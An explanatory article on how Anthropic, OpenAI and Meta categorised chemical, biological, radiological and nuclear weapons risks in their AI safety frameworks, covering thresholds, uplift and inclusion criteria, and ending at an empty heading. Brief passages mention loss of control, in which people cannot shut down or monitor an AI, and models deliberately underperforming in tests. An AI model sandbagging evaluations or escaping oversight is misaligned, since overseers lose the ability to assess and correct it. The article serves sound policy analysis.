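# From CBRN to "Biological and Chemical": How AI Developers Regrouped Weapons Risks in Their Safety Frameworks

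## What CBRN covers and how AI developers came to use it

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The term comes from military defence and emergency planning. In 2023 two AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, adopted it in policies, now usually called safety frameworks, that set out which dangerous abilities they would test their models for and what they would do if a model had them. For about two years most safety frameworks treated the four types of weapon as a single risk. In 2025 Meta and OpenAI published frameworks with a category for chemical and biological weapons alone, and OpenAI moved radiological and nuclear weapons to a separate list of risks for further research. Anthropic followed with a chemical and biological category in February 2026. Other developers, and several laws, kept all four types together.

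### The four kinds of weapon

A chemical weapon injures or kills through a substance's toxicity; nerve agents are the best-known example. A biological weapon causes disease using an organism, such as a bacterium or virus, or a toxin that an organism produces. Some of these diseases pass from person to person, so the harm can spread far beyond the site of the attack. A radiological weapon, such as a "dirty bomb", scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. A nuclear weapon draws its energy from a nuclear reaction and, according to the US Army and Marine Corps manual *FM 3-100/MCWP 3-3.7.1*, causes casualties through blast, heat and radiation.

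The obstacles to making these weapons differ a good deal. For a nuclear weapon, the main obstacle is getting highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which states guard closely and which takes large industrial facilities to produce. Even someone with perfect instructions can't build the weapon without that material. A radiological weapon takes much less skill to make, but its maker still needs a strong radioactive source, which governments license and track.

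Biology is at the other end. Much of the equipment is found in ordinary laboratories, and the harder part is knowledge and practical skill, including skills that people usually learn at the bench and not from a book. Chemical weapons fall somewhere in between. The science is old, but governments control many of the ingredients, and making and handling the product safely takes competence. NATO (2022) noted in its CBRN Defence Policy that non-state actors had already used chemical weapons in Syria and Iraq, and that such groups also try to turn toxic industrial chemicals into weapons because these may be easier to acquire.

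A language model supplies information and advice, so it can help most when the main obstacle is a lack of knowledge and can do little when it is obtaining plutonium.

### Where the grouping came from

US forces long used the term "NBC" for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Army and Marine Corps manual shows why they grouped the three. It describes the effects separately, distinguishing blast and heat from toxicity, but prescribes one defence against all of them, based on avoidance, protection and decontamination. Troops in protective suits need to know that the ground is contaminated, but not necessarily how the contaminant was made.

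The longer abbreviation became common around 1998, when American planners had begun to consider that terrorists might use such materials, and radiological weapons were added to the list. NATO's 2022 policy still follows the older logic. It defines CBRN materials by the hazard they pose, whatever their origin and whether or not anyone intended them as weapons, and focuses on preventing, protecting against and recovering from their use. The definition also covers events with no attacker, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, during which NATO members used CBRN defence equipment, according to the alliance's overview of the subject.

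The related arms control term "weapons of mass destruction" is even looser than CBRN. In *Farewell to WMD*, Enemark (2011) asks whether officials and scholars should give it up, and cites a 2006 survey in which Seth Carus found more than 40 definitions. Some cover only nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, while others match CBRN, add high explosives, or even include cyber attacks. Treaties mostly deal with each type of weapon separately, with one convention banning biological weapons, another banning chemical weapons, and a separate set of agreements on nuclear arms.

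The term CBRN groups four kinds of weapons because they call for similar responses. An AI developer, however, wants to know whether its model would help somebody make or use a weapon, so how a person would get the weapon matters more than how responders would clean up afterwards. A grouping that suits a decontamination unit could therefore be a poor fit for a developer.

### Categories, thresholds and safeguards

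The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a safety framework as a way for developers to identify, evaluate and mitigate severe risks, typically CBRN and advanced cyber risks. In a framework, a category names a kind of harm, such as CBRN, and a capability threshold within that category describes a level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Safeguards include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, restricting who may use it, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft.

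Developers write the thresholds down in advance because some safeguards take a long time to build, and because a company deciding case by case, with a finished model waiting for release, may find it hard to weigh the risks against the benefits. A threshold can be based on a model's capabilities, the computing power used to train it, an estimated probability of harm, or a list of outcomes the developer will not accept. Early in 2025, the Frontier Model Forum found that capability thresholds were the most common, as a compromise, because they track danger more closely than computing power does and capabilities are easier to measure than the probability of a disaster is to estimate. However, a capability measured in a test may not reflect how people would use the model in practice.

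Most weapons thresholds are based on uplift, the extra help a model gives someone beyond what they could get without it. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) set the baseline at what people could already get from sources such as search engines and textbooks. It also outlined a test that would give the model to one group of people with roughly a real attacker's skills, withhold it from a similar group, and compare how well they did. Other companies' models did not count towards the baseline, since otherwise each developer could have excused its own model by pointing to another's.

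Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024, for example, restated a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. A model would cross the policy's CBRN weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it. Crossing the threshold would require safeguards that Anthropic calls the ASL-3 standards (ASL is short for AI Safety Level). The deployment standard has to hold up against persistent attempts at misuse, and the security standard has to protect the model's weights from most attackers, including criminal and terrorist groups.

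To decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic first checked whether the model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed. If so, staff carried out a longer assessment. They mapped the most likely and most serious ways someone could cause the harm and tested the model for the abilities involved. They also tested versions without safety training, because a model may refuse tasks it is able to do, and forecast how much results might rise before the next round of testing. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

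### The first frameworks

Anthropic published the first version of its policy on September 19, 2023. The policy addressed catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and gave CBRN and cyber threats as examples of how people might misuse a model to cause one. Anthropic defined CBRN in a footnote, adding that some of the four domains would become "more or less relevant for evaluation over time". It had already tested a model similar to its Claude 2 for biological risks. It made biological weapons its "first area of effort" and expected to work with specialists on the wider CBRN field later.

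OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed three months later, on December 18. It made CBRN one of four tracked risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy (a model's ability to act, copy itself or improve itself without human help). OpenAI scored each category on four levels, both before and after safeguards. The CBRN levels distinguished known threats, meaning weapons people have made before, from novel ones.

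| Level | What a model at this level can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Give information about as useful as textbooks and search engines | OpenAI may release it |
| Medium | Give experts meaningfully better help towards a known threat | OpenAI may release it |
| High | Enable an expert to develop a novel threat, or give people with basic training in a relevant field meaningfully better help towards a CBRN threat | Stronger security, and no release until safeguards bring the risk down to medium |
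| Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, help anyone at all to create a known one, or, connected to equipment, complete the work without human intervention | No further development until safeguards bring the risk down to high, except work that improves safety |

OpenAI briefly explained its choice of categories with three considerations: specially adapted models may show more of what they can do in a particular domain, and abilities in different domains may improve at different rates; specialists can design tests for their own field; and narrow safeguards cause less disruption than broad ones. It said it grouped some risks together for "operational efficiencies" and to keep the set of categories fairly compact.

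That reason is convenience, and it would justify many other groupings equally well. If anything, the three considerations count against treating CBRN as a unit. A virologist lacks the expertise to write a test on nuclear engineering, and a model might well improve in one field without improving in the other. OpenAI did not argue that the four kinds of weapons are alike in the ways that matter for an AI model. It seems to have adopted an existing term, which was reasonable in a document it labelled a beta and whose thresholds it called speculative.

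The text also focused heavily on biology. Its example of basic training was an introductory undergraduate biology course, its example of a defence that might fail was a vaccine, and its benchmark for a highly dangerous novel threat was a biological agent of the most serious class. The sample scorecard, which contained placeholders instead of results, had the same focus. Two sample tests compared people using a search engine and a GPT model with people using only a search engine. The first test involved trained biologists and the second biology students. OpenAI added one sentence to each test saying that the same held for chemistry, nuclear and radiological subjects. A third test, on finding suppliers, covered only biology.

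In the table of levels, OpenAI explained why help for people with only basic training would call for drastic action. It wrote that this was especially so for biological and chemical risks, because "their material requirements are not as onerous". Sixteen months later, OpenAI divided the category along this same distinction. It gave no further argument for grouping chemistry with biology, though there was some separate reason to pay attention to chemistry, since testers had tried early language models on chemical questions before either framework appeared.

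### What the choice of category decides

The wording of a category affects what a developer tests for and how much it has to prove. In 2023 Anthropic planned to work out, for each domain, who might attempt what, then which abilities would make the attempt more likely to succeed, and then how to test for those abilities. A domain that is not on the list does not go through this process. Under the 2024 policy, for every threshold, Anthropic also had to make the case that it had left no substantial threat unexamined. For a threshold on CBRN weapons, that case has to cover four kinds of weapon, so the developer has less to prove if the threshold covers only two.

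The category also determines when safeguards begin. OpenAI's levels referred to "a CBRN threat", so any one of the four weapon types could raise the whole category to high. If models become dangerous in biology first, biology will set the score, and removing nuclear weapons from the category will seldom change it. The removal would matter for a model with a marked ability in nuclear matters and a modest one in biology, because its nuclear ability would not trigger any safeguards under the framework. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (2026) reports that several leading developers have already added restrictions to their systems because they could not rule out that their models might help novices develop chemical or biological weapons.

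The grouping also affects what outsiders can learn from published results. OpenAI's sample scorecard had a single line for CBRN, with one level before safeguards and one after. Readers of such a line cannot tell which of the four types of weapon produced the score, or whether the testers gave all four the same attention. With a narrower category, readers learn more about the weapons it covers, but they learn only what the developer chooses to publish about the others.

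A framework can also include a capability without setting a threshold for it. In 2024, Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability it would keep testing and report notable findings on, but left the exact threshold and safeguards for a later version. OpenAI treated nuclear and radiological weapons similarly in April 2025. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, they became a Research Category, an area that could pose a risk of severe harm but does not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking.

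## Meta's chemical and biological category of February 2025

Meta was the first developer to separate chemical and biological weapons from radiological and nuclear ones. On February 3, 2025, two months before OpenAI's revision, Meta (2025) published its Frontier AI Framework, which covered two domains: cybersecurity, and chemical and biological risks. This was Meta's first safety framework, so the company started with the narrower category instead of splitting an existing CBRN one.

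Meta had promised a framework like this when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and it published the framework shortly before the next summit, in France. In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), the Center for AI Policy pointed out that Meta was therefore not acting entirely at its own discretion. But the Center found it refreshing that a company known for promoting open-source AI now accepted that some models may be too dangerous to release. This mattered in practice because Meta planned to keep publishing its models' weights, and a developer can't filter the requests people make to a downloaded copy or take the copy back.

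Meta later issued version 1.1 of the framework. The change log attached to the framework's 2026 successor lists only the original version, so it omits the changes made in version 1.1.

### From outcome to threshold

Meta started from the events it wanted to prevent, whereas most developers set limits on capabilities. It argued that the same capability can serve good and bad purposes, and that capabilities change faster than the outcomes people want to avoid. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) calls thresholds like Meta's outcome-based.

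The method has four steps. Meta's staff, with outside experts where needed, first identify a catastrophic outcome, such as unskilled groups getting hold of known weapons. They then map the routes to that outcome and write one or more threat scenarios, each describing who does what in an essential part of a route. For each scenario, they list the enabling capabilities, which are the things a model would have to do well for the scenario to work. Finally, they test the model for those capabilities. If it falls short, training continues. If it has all of them, Meta investigates whether the model would "uniquely enable" the scenario, which Meta defines as the scenario not occurring without this particular model.

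Each scenario covers an essential part of the route to the outcome, so a model that can't help anyone complete that part can't enable the outcome. But a model that helps people complete one hard part might not help them with the next. If a model appeared to uniquely enable a scenario, Meta would pause development and look for other barriers. It would add any it found to the framework as new scenarios and reassess the model, which could then drop to a lower threshold.

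Meta set three risk thresholds. A model is "critical" if it would uniquely enable at least one scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk; Meta then stops development and restricts access to a small number of experts. A model is "high" if it gives significant uplift towards a scenario without enabling it; Meta doesn't release it but works on safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate. A "moderate" model gives no significant uplift, and Meta may release it. Meta didn't set numerical cutoffs for these levels because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature. Experts weigh the evidence, and senior managers make the final assessment.

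"Uniquely enable" is a very demanding test. If Meta and another company have equally capable models, and either model would enable a group to complete the scenario, then the scenario would occur without Meta's model, so Meta's model would never meet a literal reading of the critical threshold. The "high" threshold covers some of these cases because it requires only significant uplift, but the baseline for uplift has a similar weakness. Meta defined an uplift study as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models, including rival companies' models, which Anthropic had excluded from its baseline in 2023.

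### What the chemical and biological outcomes cover

Meta listed three outcomes in the domain and numbered them CB 1 to CB 3. It withheld the detailed steps within each scenario for security reasons.

| Outcome in 2025 | Weapons | Skill of the actors | Threat scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB 1: proliferation | Known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons | Low and moderate | Small cells gain enough scientific and operational ability to succeed at complex chemical and biological work; small cells can consistently carry out complex biological laboratory protocols |
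| CB 2: proliferation | High-impact biological weapons, equivalent in capability to known agents | High | A well-resourced group procures a high-impact biological agent and scales up production; such a group improves a medium-impact biological agent to match a high-impact one |
| CB 3: development | High-impact biological weapons with novel capabilities | High | A group with extensive resources meaningfully speeds up the development of a novel biological agent |

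Only CB 1 names chemical weapons, and its second scenario is about biology alone, so chemistry appears in just one of the five scenarios. The enabling capabilities also focus mostly on biology. Meta listed graduate-level knowledge of chemistry, biology and biochemistry for that one scenario, and elsewhere referred to biological protocols, tools for biological design, or doctoral-level skill in whatever specialty the threat required.

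Although the domain's title covers both chemical and biological weapons, no outcome on the 2025 list covered a model helping trained chemists produce a high-impact chemical weapon or design a new one. OpenAI's 2023 framework distinguished known from novel threats across all four weapon types, whereas Meta did so only for biological weapons. Meta didn't explain why it treated chemical and biological weapons differently. It may have thought that a chemical attack, which doesn't spread from person to person, would rarely reach the scale of a high-impact biological one, but this is a guess, and Meta's list of terms doesn't define "medium-impact" or "high-impact".

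CB 1 is the most conventional of the three. The Frontier Model Forum found that developers' biosafety thresholds were mostly slight variations on one idea, whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. CB 1 is Meta's version of this idea, and it also covers chemical weapons. CB 2 and CB 3 concern people who already have the expertise, and they don't cover chemical weapons.

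The domain's title matters less in this framework than "CBRN" did in OpenAI's, because Meta's thresholds depend on individual scenarios. Meta defined a risk domain only as the "thematic grouping" to which a set of outcomes belongs. A model that uniquely enabled one scenario could reach the critical threshold regardless of its performance on the others. Meta therefore didn't need to argue that chemical and biological risks are alike in order to group them, and it made no such argument. It could also have added a nuclear outcome without rewriting the rest.

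### The criteria, and the weapons left out

Meta published four criteria for including a risk, and a risk had to satisfy all of them:

- Plausible: Meta can identify a causal pathway to the outcome and define at least one scenario along it that testers can simulate.
- Catastrophic: the harm would be large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- Net new: existing tools and resources don't currently allow the outcome as described, meaning at that scale, by that kind of actor or for that cost.
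- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the catastrophic effects immediately, or no feasible remedy could prevent them.

OpenAI acknowledged two months later that its own criteria drew on Meta's.

The main text of the 2025 framework doesn't mention radiological or nuclear weapons, and Meta gave no reason for omitting them. It did say more generally that it preferred to concentrate on cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons, which it called the "most urgent" outcomes, instead of spreading its efforts across "a wide range of theoretical risks" that its technology might not plausibly present. That remark could apply to any omitted risk, and Meta didn't say whether it counted nuclear weapons among the theoretical ones.

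Meta's four criteria don't settle the matter either. A nuclear weapon in the hands of a terrorist group would plainly be catastrophic, immediate and new. Plausibility is less clear. A model can't supply highly enriched uranium or plutonium, but Meta's method only requires it to help with an essential part of the route, such as designing the weapon. Meta could therefore have written a scenario about design and tested for it, though the criteria don't determine whether the test would have been worth the trouble, given the shortage of material. A radiological weapon looks weaker on newness, the third criterion, since a group that had a strong source might manage with what is already available.

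The document did mention materials in its section on evaluation, where Meta wrote that it may consider whether an attacker could overcome other barriers, including access to "restricted materials" and laboratories. Meta treated access to materials there as a factor in judging a particular model, but fourteen months later used it to explain why a whole class of weapons remained outside its thresholds.

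Meta may still have tested models on nuclear questions under another policy, since it stated that the framework covered neither all the risks it assessed nor all the evaluations it ran. But because of the omission, no result in the omitted fields could stop development or block a release under the framework.

### The Advanced AI Scaling Framework of April 2026

Version 2 of Meta's framework, dated April 7, 2026, was renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It keeps the two original domains and adds a third, loss of control, which Meta defines as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and can't feasibly regain that ability. The new domain's two outcomes are losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment and losing the ability to monitor its behaviour in operation.

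The chemical and biological domain kept its three outcomes, but Meta changed some of the wording, and most of the changes bring chemistry further in:

| Outcome | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CB 1 | Biological and chemical weapons | Biological or chemical weapons |
| CB 2 | Biological weapons | Biological or chemical weapons |
| CB 3 | Biological weapons | Biological weapons |

The most substantial change is to CB 2, which now includes help for a skilled, well-funded group seeking a high-impact chemical weapon. Meta also dropped the word "biological" from the scenario about improving an agent, so it can cover chemical agents too. In CB 1, Meta replaced the scenario about biological laboratory protocols with one in which small groups learn to increase the impact of attacks that would otherwise do little harm. The skill levels did not change. CB 3 still covers only novel biological weapons,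 so no outcome specifically covers novel chemical weapons.

Meta's change log records the addition of loss of control, but the same entry does not mention that CB 2 now covers more. Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), lists chemical and biological risks as a single item and does not explain the change either. The practical detail is still more about biology than chemistry. To illustrate how well safeguards must work in this domain, Meta used BioTIER, a test of whether models refuse requests for information that could support biological weapons. A model above the moderate threshold must refuse or respond safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time against a typical set of adversarial attacks. Meta gave no equivalent figures for chemistry.

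Meta changed the thresholds more than the outcomes. It replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute" as its main standard, defining the new phrase to mean that the model is a material factor in the outcome. This removes most of the difficulty with two equally capable models, because both can be material factors. Meta kept "uniquely enable" as one of two ways to reach the critical threshold. The other is that continued development alone, before any deployment, could substantially contribute to a scenario.

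At the same time, Meta softened its labels for the measures tied to each risk level. "Stop development" became "Develop with Mitigations", and "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". The first change loosens the policy, though Meta may continue development only if catastrophic risks stay within acceptable levels. The second is smaller than it sounds, because under the 2025 text staff already had to reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk, and Meta could release moderate-risk models.

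Meta also fixed its "net new" criterion, which now compares an outcome with what people could achieve without general-purpose AI. Under the old wording, a danger could have stopped counting as new once another company's model made it possible. Meta did not make the same change to its definition of an uplift study, in which the control group still has access to existing AI models.

Version 2 of Meta's framework briefly covers radiological and nuclear weapons, which the 2025 version left out without explanation. It lists them among emerging risks that do not have thresholds yet. Meta now gives a reason, writing that "materials access is a strong bottleneck to nuclear risk", as opposed to the expert-level information that a model could provide. It says it will keep consulting specialists on whether and how to test for both kinds of risk.

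Meta's reason for leaving out nuclear weapons, that the material is hard to obtain, is sound but doesn't cover radiological weapons, which Meta placed under the same heading. It also fits poorly with the general explanation for that heading, which is that existing ways of evaluating these risks are too undeveloped to use. Better tests should eventually bring nuclear weapons into the framework if immature tests are the obstacle, but they would change nothing if the obstacle is material. Immaturity also didn't keep loss of control out. Meta called threat modelling in that field nascent too, yet admitted it as a full domain by concentrating on the parts it could measure. The exclusion of nuclear weapons must therefore rest mainly on the difficulty of obtaining material, which is a matter of degree. Under CB 2, Meta counts procuring a high-impact biological or chemical agent as something a model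 might help with. It must believe that plutonium is far harder to get, which is surely right, but it didn't say how hard a material must be to obtain to justify exclusion, or whether a radioactive source would qualify.

Physical autonomy, meaning AI that controls drones, robots or infrastructure, shares the heading with radiological and nuclear weapons. Meta drafted a sample outcome, a scenario and a possible first test for physical autonomy, but none of these for radiological and nuclear weapons.

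Version 2 of the framework appears to be the latest. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated July 9, still uses the same three domains. In that report, Meta could not rule out that the model, before safeguards, had reached "high" in the chemical and biological domain. Meta has committed to updating the framework at least every twelve months, so the next version is due by April 2027.

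## OpenAI's split of CBRN in April 2025

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025, ten weeks after Meta published its framework. Meta had started with a narrow category, but OpenAI had tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as one category since its 2023 beta, so it had to split that category and decide where to place each risk.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts dangerous capabilities on two lists. The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI prepares safeguards for these in advance and measures them at every covered release, including every frontier model it plans to offer outside the company. The Research Categories don't yet meet the criteria for tracking. Nuclear and radiological weapons share one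 entry on this second list, and the other four entries concern a model's own conduct, such as deliberately underperforming in tests.

A Tracked Category has capability thresholds, and OpenAI may not release a model that reaches one until it has put safeguards in place. For a Research Category, which has no thresholds, OpenAI promised only to study how the harm might occur, develop better tests, and share summaries of its findings where feasible. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that oversees the framework, periodically reviews the results and can recommend changes.

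### The five criteria

OpenAI's criteria, which drew partly on Meta's, all depend on the term "severe harm," which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

OpenAI considers a risk plausible if it can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI would enable severe harm, so a weapon's destructiveness alone isn't enough. OpenAI didn't say how likely the pathway has to be.

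A risk is measurable if OpenAI can build or adopt capability tests that closely track the potential for the harm. Meta had included a similar requirement under plausibility, asking for a scenario that testers can simulate, but OpenAI made it a separate condition. The condition is sensible for a policy built on test results, but it can keep even a very large risk off the list if nobody knows how to test for it.

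OpenAI counts a risk as severe only if a plausible threat model (an account of who would do what, and how) leads to harm on the scale it defined. Most violent crime falls well below that scale, and OpenAI handles lesser harms through its other safety work.

OpenAI counts a risk as net new if people couldn't bring about the outcome with existing tools, such as those available in 2021, and without frontier AI. As in Meta's version, the comparison covers the scale of the harm, the kind of actor and the cost. These factors matter for weapons because states have had chemical, biological and nuclear weapons for decades, so the weapons themselves aren't new, but a novice making one would be. By explicitly excluding frontier AI, OpenAI also avoids the problem with rival models in Meta's 2025 wording.

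Finally, the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. Either people feel it at once, as with an explosion, or no feasible measure can stop it, as with an epidemic with no treatment. This excludes slower harms that a company or government would have time to correct.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability has to meet all five criteria. That is the natural reading of OpenAI's text, but OpenAI applies the criteria through what it calls a holistic assessment, very little of which it published. It came closest to a worked example with self-improvement, which it described as plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, but it gave no similar account of biological or chemical weapons.

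### Why nuclear and radiological weapons moved

OpenAI explained the move in a single paragraph. It accepted that basic information about nuclear weapons design is public, but said that making a working weapon also takes a great deal of classified information and expertise. It also cited physical barriers, such as access to fissile material, specialised equipment and ballistics. Given the resources required and the legal controls on information and equipment, OpenAI concluded that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development "outside a classified context".

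The paragraph's two arguments bear on different criteria. The physical barriers make the risk less plausible, because a model can give advice but can't supply plutonium, while classification makes the risk harder to measure, because a company can't easily write a test or mark the answers when its staff aren't allowed to see the relevant information. OpenAI didn't say which criterion nuclear weapons fail, but its general description of Research Categories suggests measurability. It gives only two reasons for putting a capability there, and nuclear weapons fit the first, that the capability needs more research before anyone can measure it rigorously, but not the second, that it poses no direct risk but could weaken safeguards against other risks.

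If the main obstacle is measuring these risks, the US government could help, and OpenAI did promise to consult national security officials on how to assess them. But secrecy is a poor reason to think the risk is small. It probably keeps the most dangerous material out of a model's training data, but it also makes it hard for outside testers to recognise when a model has worked out something dangerous.

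These reasons barely apply to radiological weapons. A dirty bomb needs no fissile material or ballistics, and making one requires far less secret knowledge. OpenAI called the radiological risks "related but distinct" and said that its nuclear work informs its work on them. It said it would prioritize nuclear research because its unpublished analysis suggested that nuclear risks are likely to be substantially more severe. Greater severity is a reason to study nuclear weapons first, but it doesn't explain why radiological weapons fail the criteria.

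The category's definition also treats radiological and nuclear threats differently. A model has to enable someone to create a radiological threat, but it only has to significantly accelerate the development of a nuclear weapon, or access to one, while the people involved remain undetected. If a model had either ability, OpenAI suggests strengthening safeguards in consultation with the US government. Its suggested response for autonomous replication, another Research Category, is to make it a Tracked Category, which it doesn't suggest for nuclear and radiological weapons.

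OpenAI said that, despite the move, it still builds safeguards against high-risk questions about making weapons and tests whether its models refuse them. Those refusal tests don't measure how much a model could help someone who got past the refusal. OpenAI measures that at each covered release for tracked capabilities, but doesn't guarantee it will for Research Categories.

### Applying the criteria to all four weapons

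OpenAI didn't publish an assessment of each weapon against each criterion, so the table is an attempt at one. Entries marked "stated" are judgements from OpenAI's own documents. The others are inferences from the wording of the criteria and the obstacles to making each weapon.

| Criterion | Biological | Chemical | Nuclear | Radiological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes, because knowledge and skill are major obstacles | Yes, though controls on ingredients limit what advice can achieve | Doubtful, given the physical barriers (barriers stated) | Weak, because the main obstacle is getting a radioactive source |
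| Measurable | Yes (stated) | Yes (stated for the joint category), but OpenAI names no chemical test | Not fully, because of classification (limits on study stated) | Probably easier than nuclear |
| Severe | Yes, possibly millions of deaths (stated) | Possibly, but less than biological (comparison stated) | Yes, and more than radiological (comparison stated) | Unclear: probably few deaths, but perhaps a very costly clean-up |
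| Net new | Yes, if novices could do it | Yes for novices, less clearly for organised groups | Yes, for a terrorist group | Doubtful, because a group with a source needs little help |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes, especially if the disease spreads | Yes, the injuries are immediate | Yes | Partly: contamination is immediate, but people can clean up some of it |

Biological weapons clearly meet every test. Nuclear weapons would meet three, but the other two are doubtful, which is consistent with OpenAI's decision. Radiological weapons look weakest on plausibility and newness, which would be a better reason to leave them out than the one OpenAI gave.

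Chemical weapons are harder to classify. A chemical attack doesn't spread from person to person, so the harm depends on how much of the substance the attackers have and how many people they can expose to it. An attack that gravely injures thousands is conceivable, but it isn't obvious that a novice with a chatbot could carry one out. OpenAI may have good grounds for thinking a novice could, but it hasn't published them.

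OpenAI's criteria did not require chemical weapons to qualify on their own. A category is severe if there is a plausible threat model "within the capability area" that would lead to severe harm, so one biological threat model is enough to qualify the whole biological and chemical category. It could have qualified the old CBRN category in the same way. OpenAI looked at nuclear weapons separately and removed them, but it published no separate assessment of chemical weapons to justify keeping them.

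Measurability raises a similar difficulty. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), its announcement of the new version, OpenAI described Tracked Categories as established areas in which it has "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". The one example OpenAI gave of such an evaluation in the biological and chemical category deals with biological weapons.

### The High threshold

OpenAI reduced the beta's four levels to two, High and Critical, because Low and Medium had not affected its decisions in practice. In general, High means that a model significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical means that it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

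A model is High in the biological and chemical category if it can give "novice" actors meaningful counterfactual assistance that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". Nearly every word in this definition affects how much a model must be able to do:

- "Counterfactual" makes this a threshold based on uplift. The baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Later models therefore don't raise the baseline, even if everyone uses them.
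- "Meaningful" has no number attached, so the Safety Advisory Group has to judge how much help is enough.
- A "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. This excludes people with no training at all, although the word suggests them.
- "Enables them to create" asks for more than useful advice. If a model takes a novice through most of the work but leaves them stuck at an essential step, it hasn't enabled them to create anything.
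- "Known" limits the threshold to weapons people have made before.
- "Biological or chemical" means that, on a literal reading, help with chemical weapons alone is enough to make a model High.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), Stein-Perlman also pointed out that the definition doesn't make clear whether the model has to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. If one novice in ten thousand is enough, an unusually gifted and persistent person could put a model over the threshold. If the typical novice has to succeed, a model could be dangerous for years before it reached the threshold.

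OpenAI associates this threshold with the danger that terrorist attacks using known biological or chemical weapons will become more likely and more frequent. OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model, and it must also protect the model's weights from theft.

Other companies' models can still affect OpenAI's safeguards, though they don't change the baseline. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

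The beta rated a model High if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat. In version 2, High covers only novices and known threats, and help for experts appears only under Critical, which requires the new weapon to be "highly dangerous". At least on a literal reading, a model that helped an expert develop a new weapon of moderate danger would meet neither definition in version 2.

### The Critical threshold

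A model can reach Critical in two ways. The first is by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. OpenAI's example is a threat comparable to a new "CDC Class A biological agent". The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ranks biological agents by the danger they pose to the public, and OpenAI describes Class A agents as having high mortality and spreading easily.

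The comparison is only an example, so it doesn't formally exclude a new chemical weapon. But such a weapon would have to be about as dangerous as the example, and chemical weapons don't spread from person to person. OpenAI describes the corresponding harm as millions of deaths and serious disruption of public life, with few defences available. It's difficult to see how a chemical weapon could match that, so in practice a model could probably reach Critical this way only through biological weapons.

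A model also counts as Critical if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis of a "regulated or novel biological threat" without human intervention. This clause covers both known and new agents, but only biological ones. A model that ran a laboratory and made a nerve agent without human help wouldn't meet it, and would count as Critical only if the result were comparable to the example in the other clause. In the beta, the corresponding clause covered CBRN threats in general.

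OpenAI gave no reason for leaving chemistry out here. The simplest explanation is that an automated chemical laboratory, though very dangerous, couldn't start a pandemic. If so, OpenAI was treating chemical weapons as a lesser danger that belongs at High, not Critical. That position is defensible, but readers have to infer it from the wording of a table.

Reaching Critical has much heavier consequences than reaching High. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, and in April 2025 it hadn't specified any. OpenAI also says it would contribute to better public policy and to pandemic preparedness, which is also a response to disease.

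### One set of tests for two weapons

According to footnote 5, attached to the category's title, OpenAI will build safeguards against both biological and chemical threats. But because biological threats are potentially more severe, it will prioritize biological tests and use them as the indicators of High and Critical capability for the whole category.

The category's title and its High threshold therefore both include chemical weapons, but OpenAI uses a model's results in biology to decide whether it has met the threshold. If a model reaches High in biology, OpenAI must add safeguards for chemistry too, even if the model is poor at chemistry. The tests it relies on may also miss a model that becomes dangerous in chemistry first.

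The arrangement works if models gain biological ability no later than chemical ability, or if the two improve together. There is some reason to expect the two to improve together, because better general reasoning and better use of scientific literature should help a model in both fields, and some practical skills, such as working out why an experiment failed, partly carry over. Testing one field thoroughly also takes less work than testing two.

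The greater severity of biological weapons, OpenAI's stated reason, justifies testing for them first, but it doesn't show that a biology score predicts what a model can do in chemistry. To show that, OpenAI would need to give a range of models both kinds of test and compare the results, and it cited no such comparison. The footnote also fits awkwardly with the criterion of measurability, under which tests should closely track the potential for the harm. A virology test tracks the potential for chemical harm only if models' abilities in the two fields are correlated.

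### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

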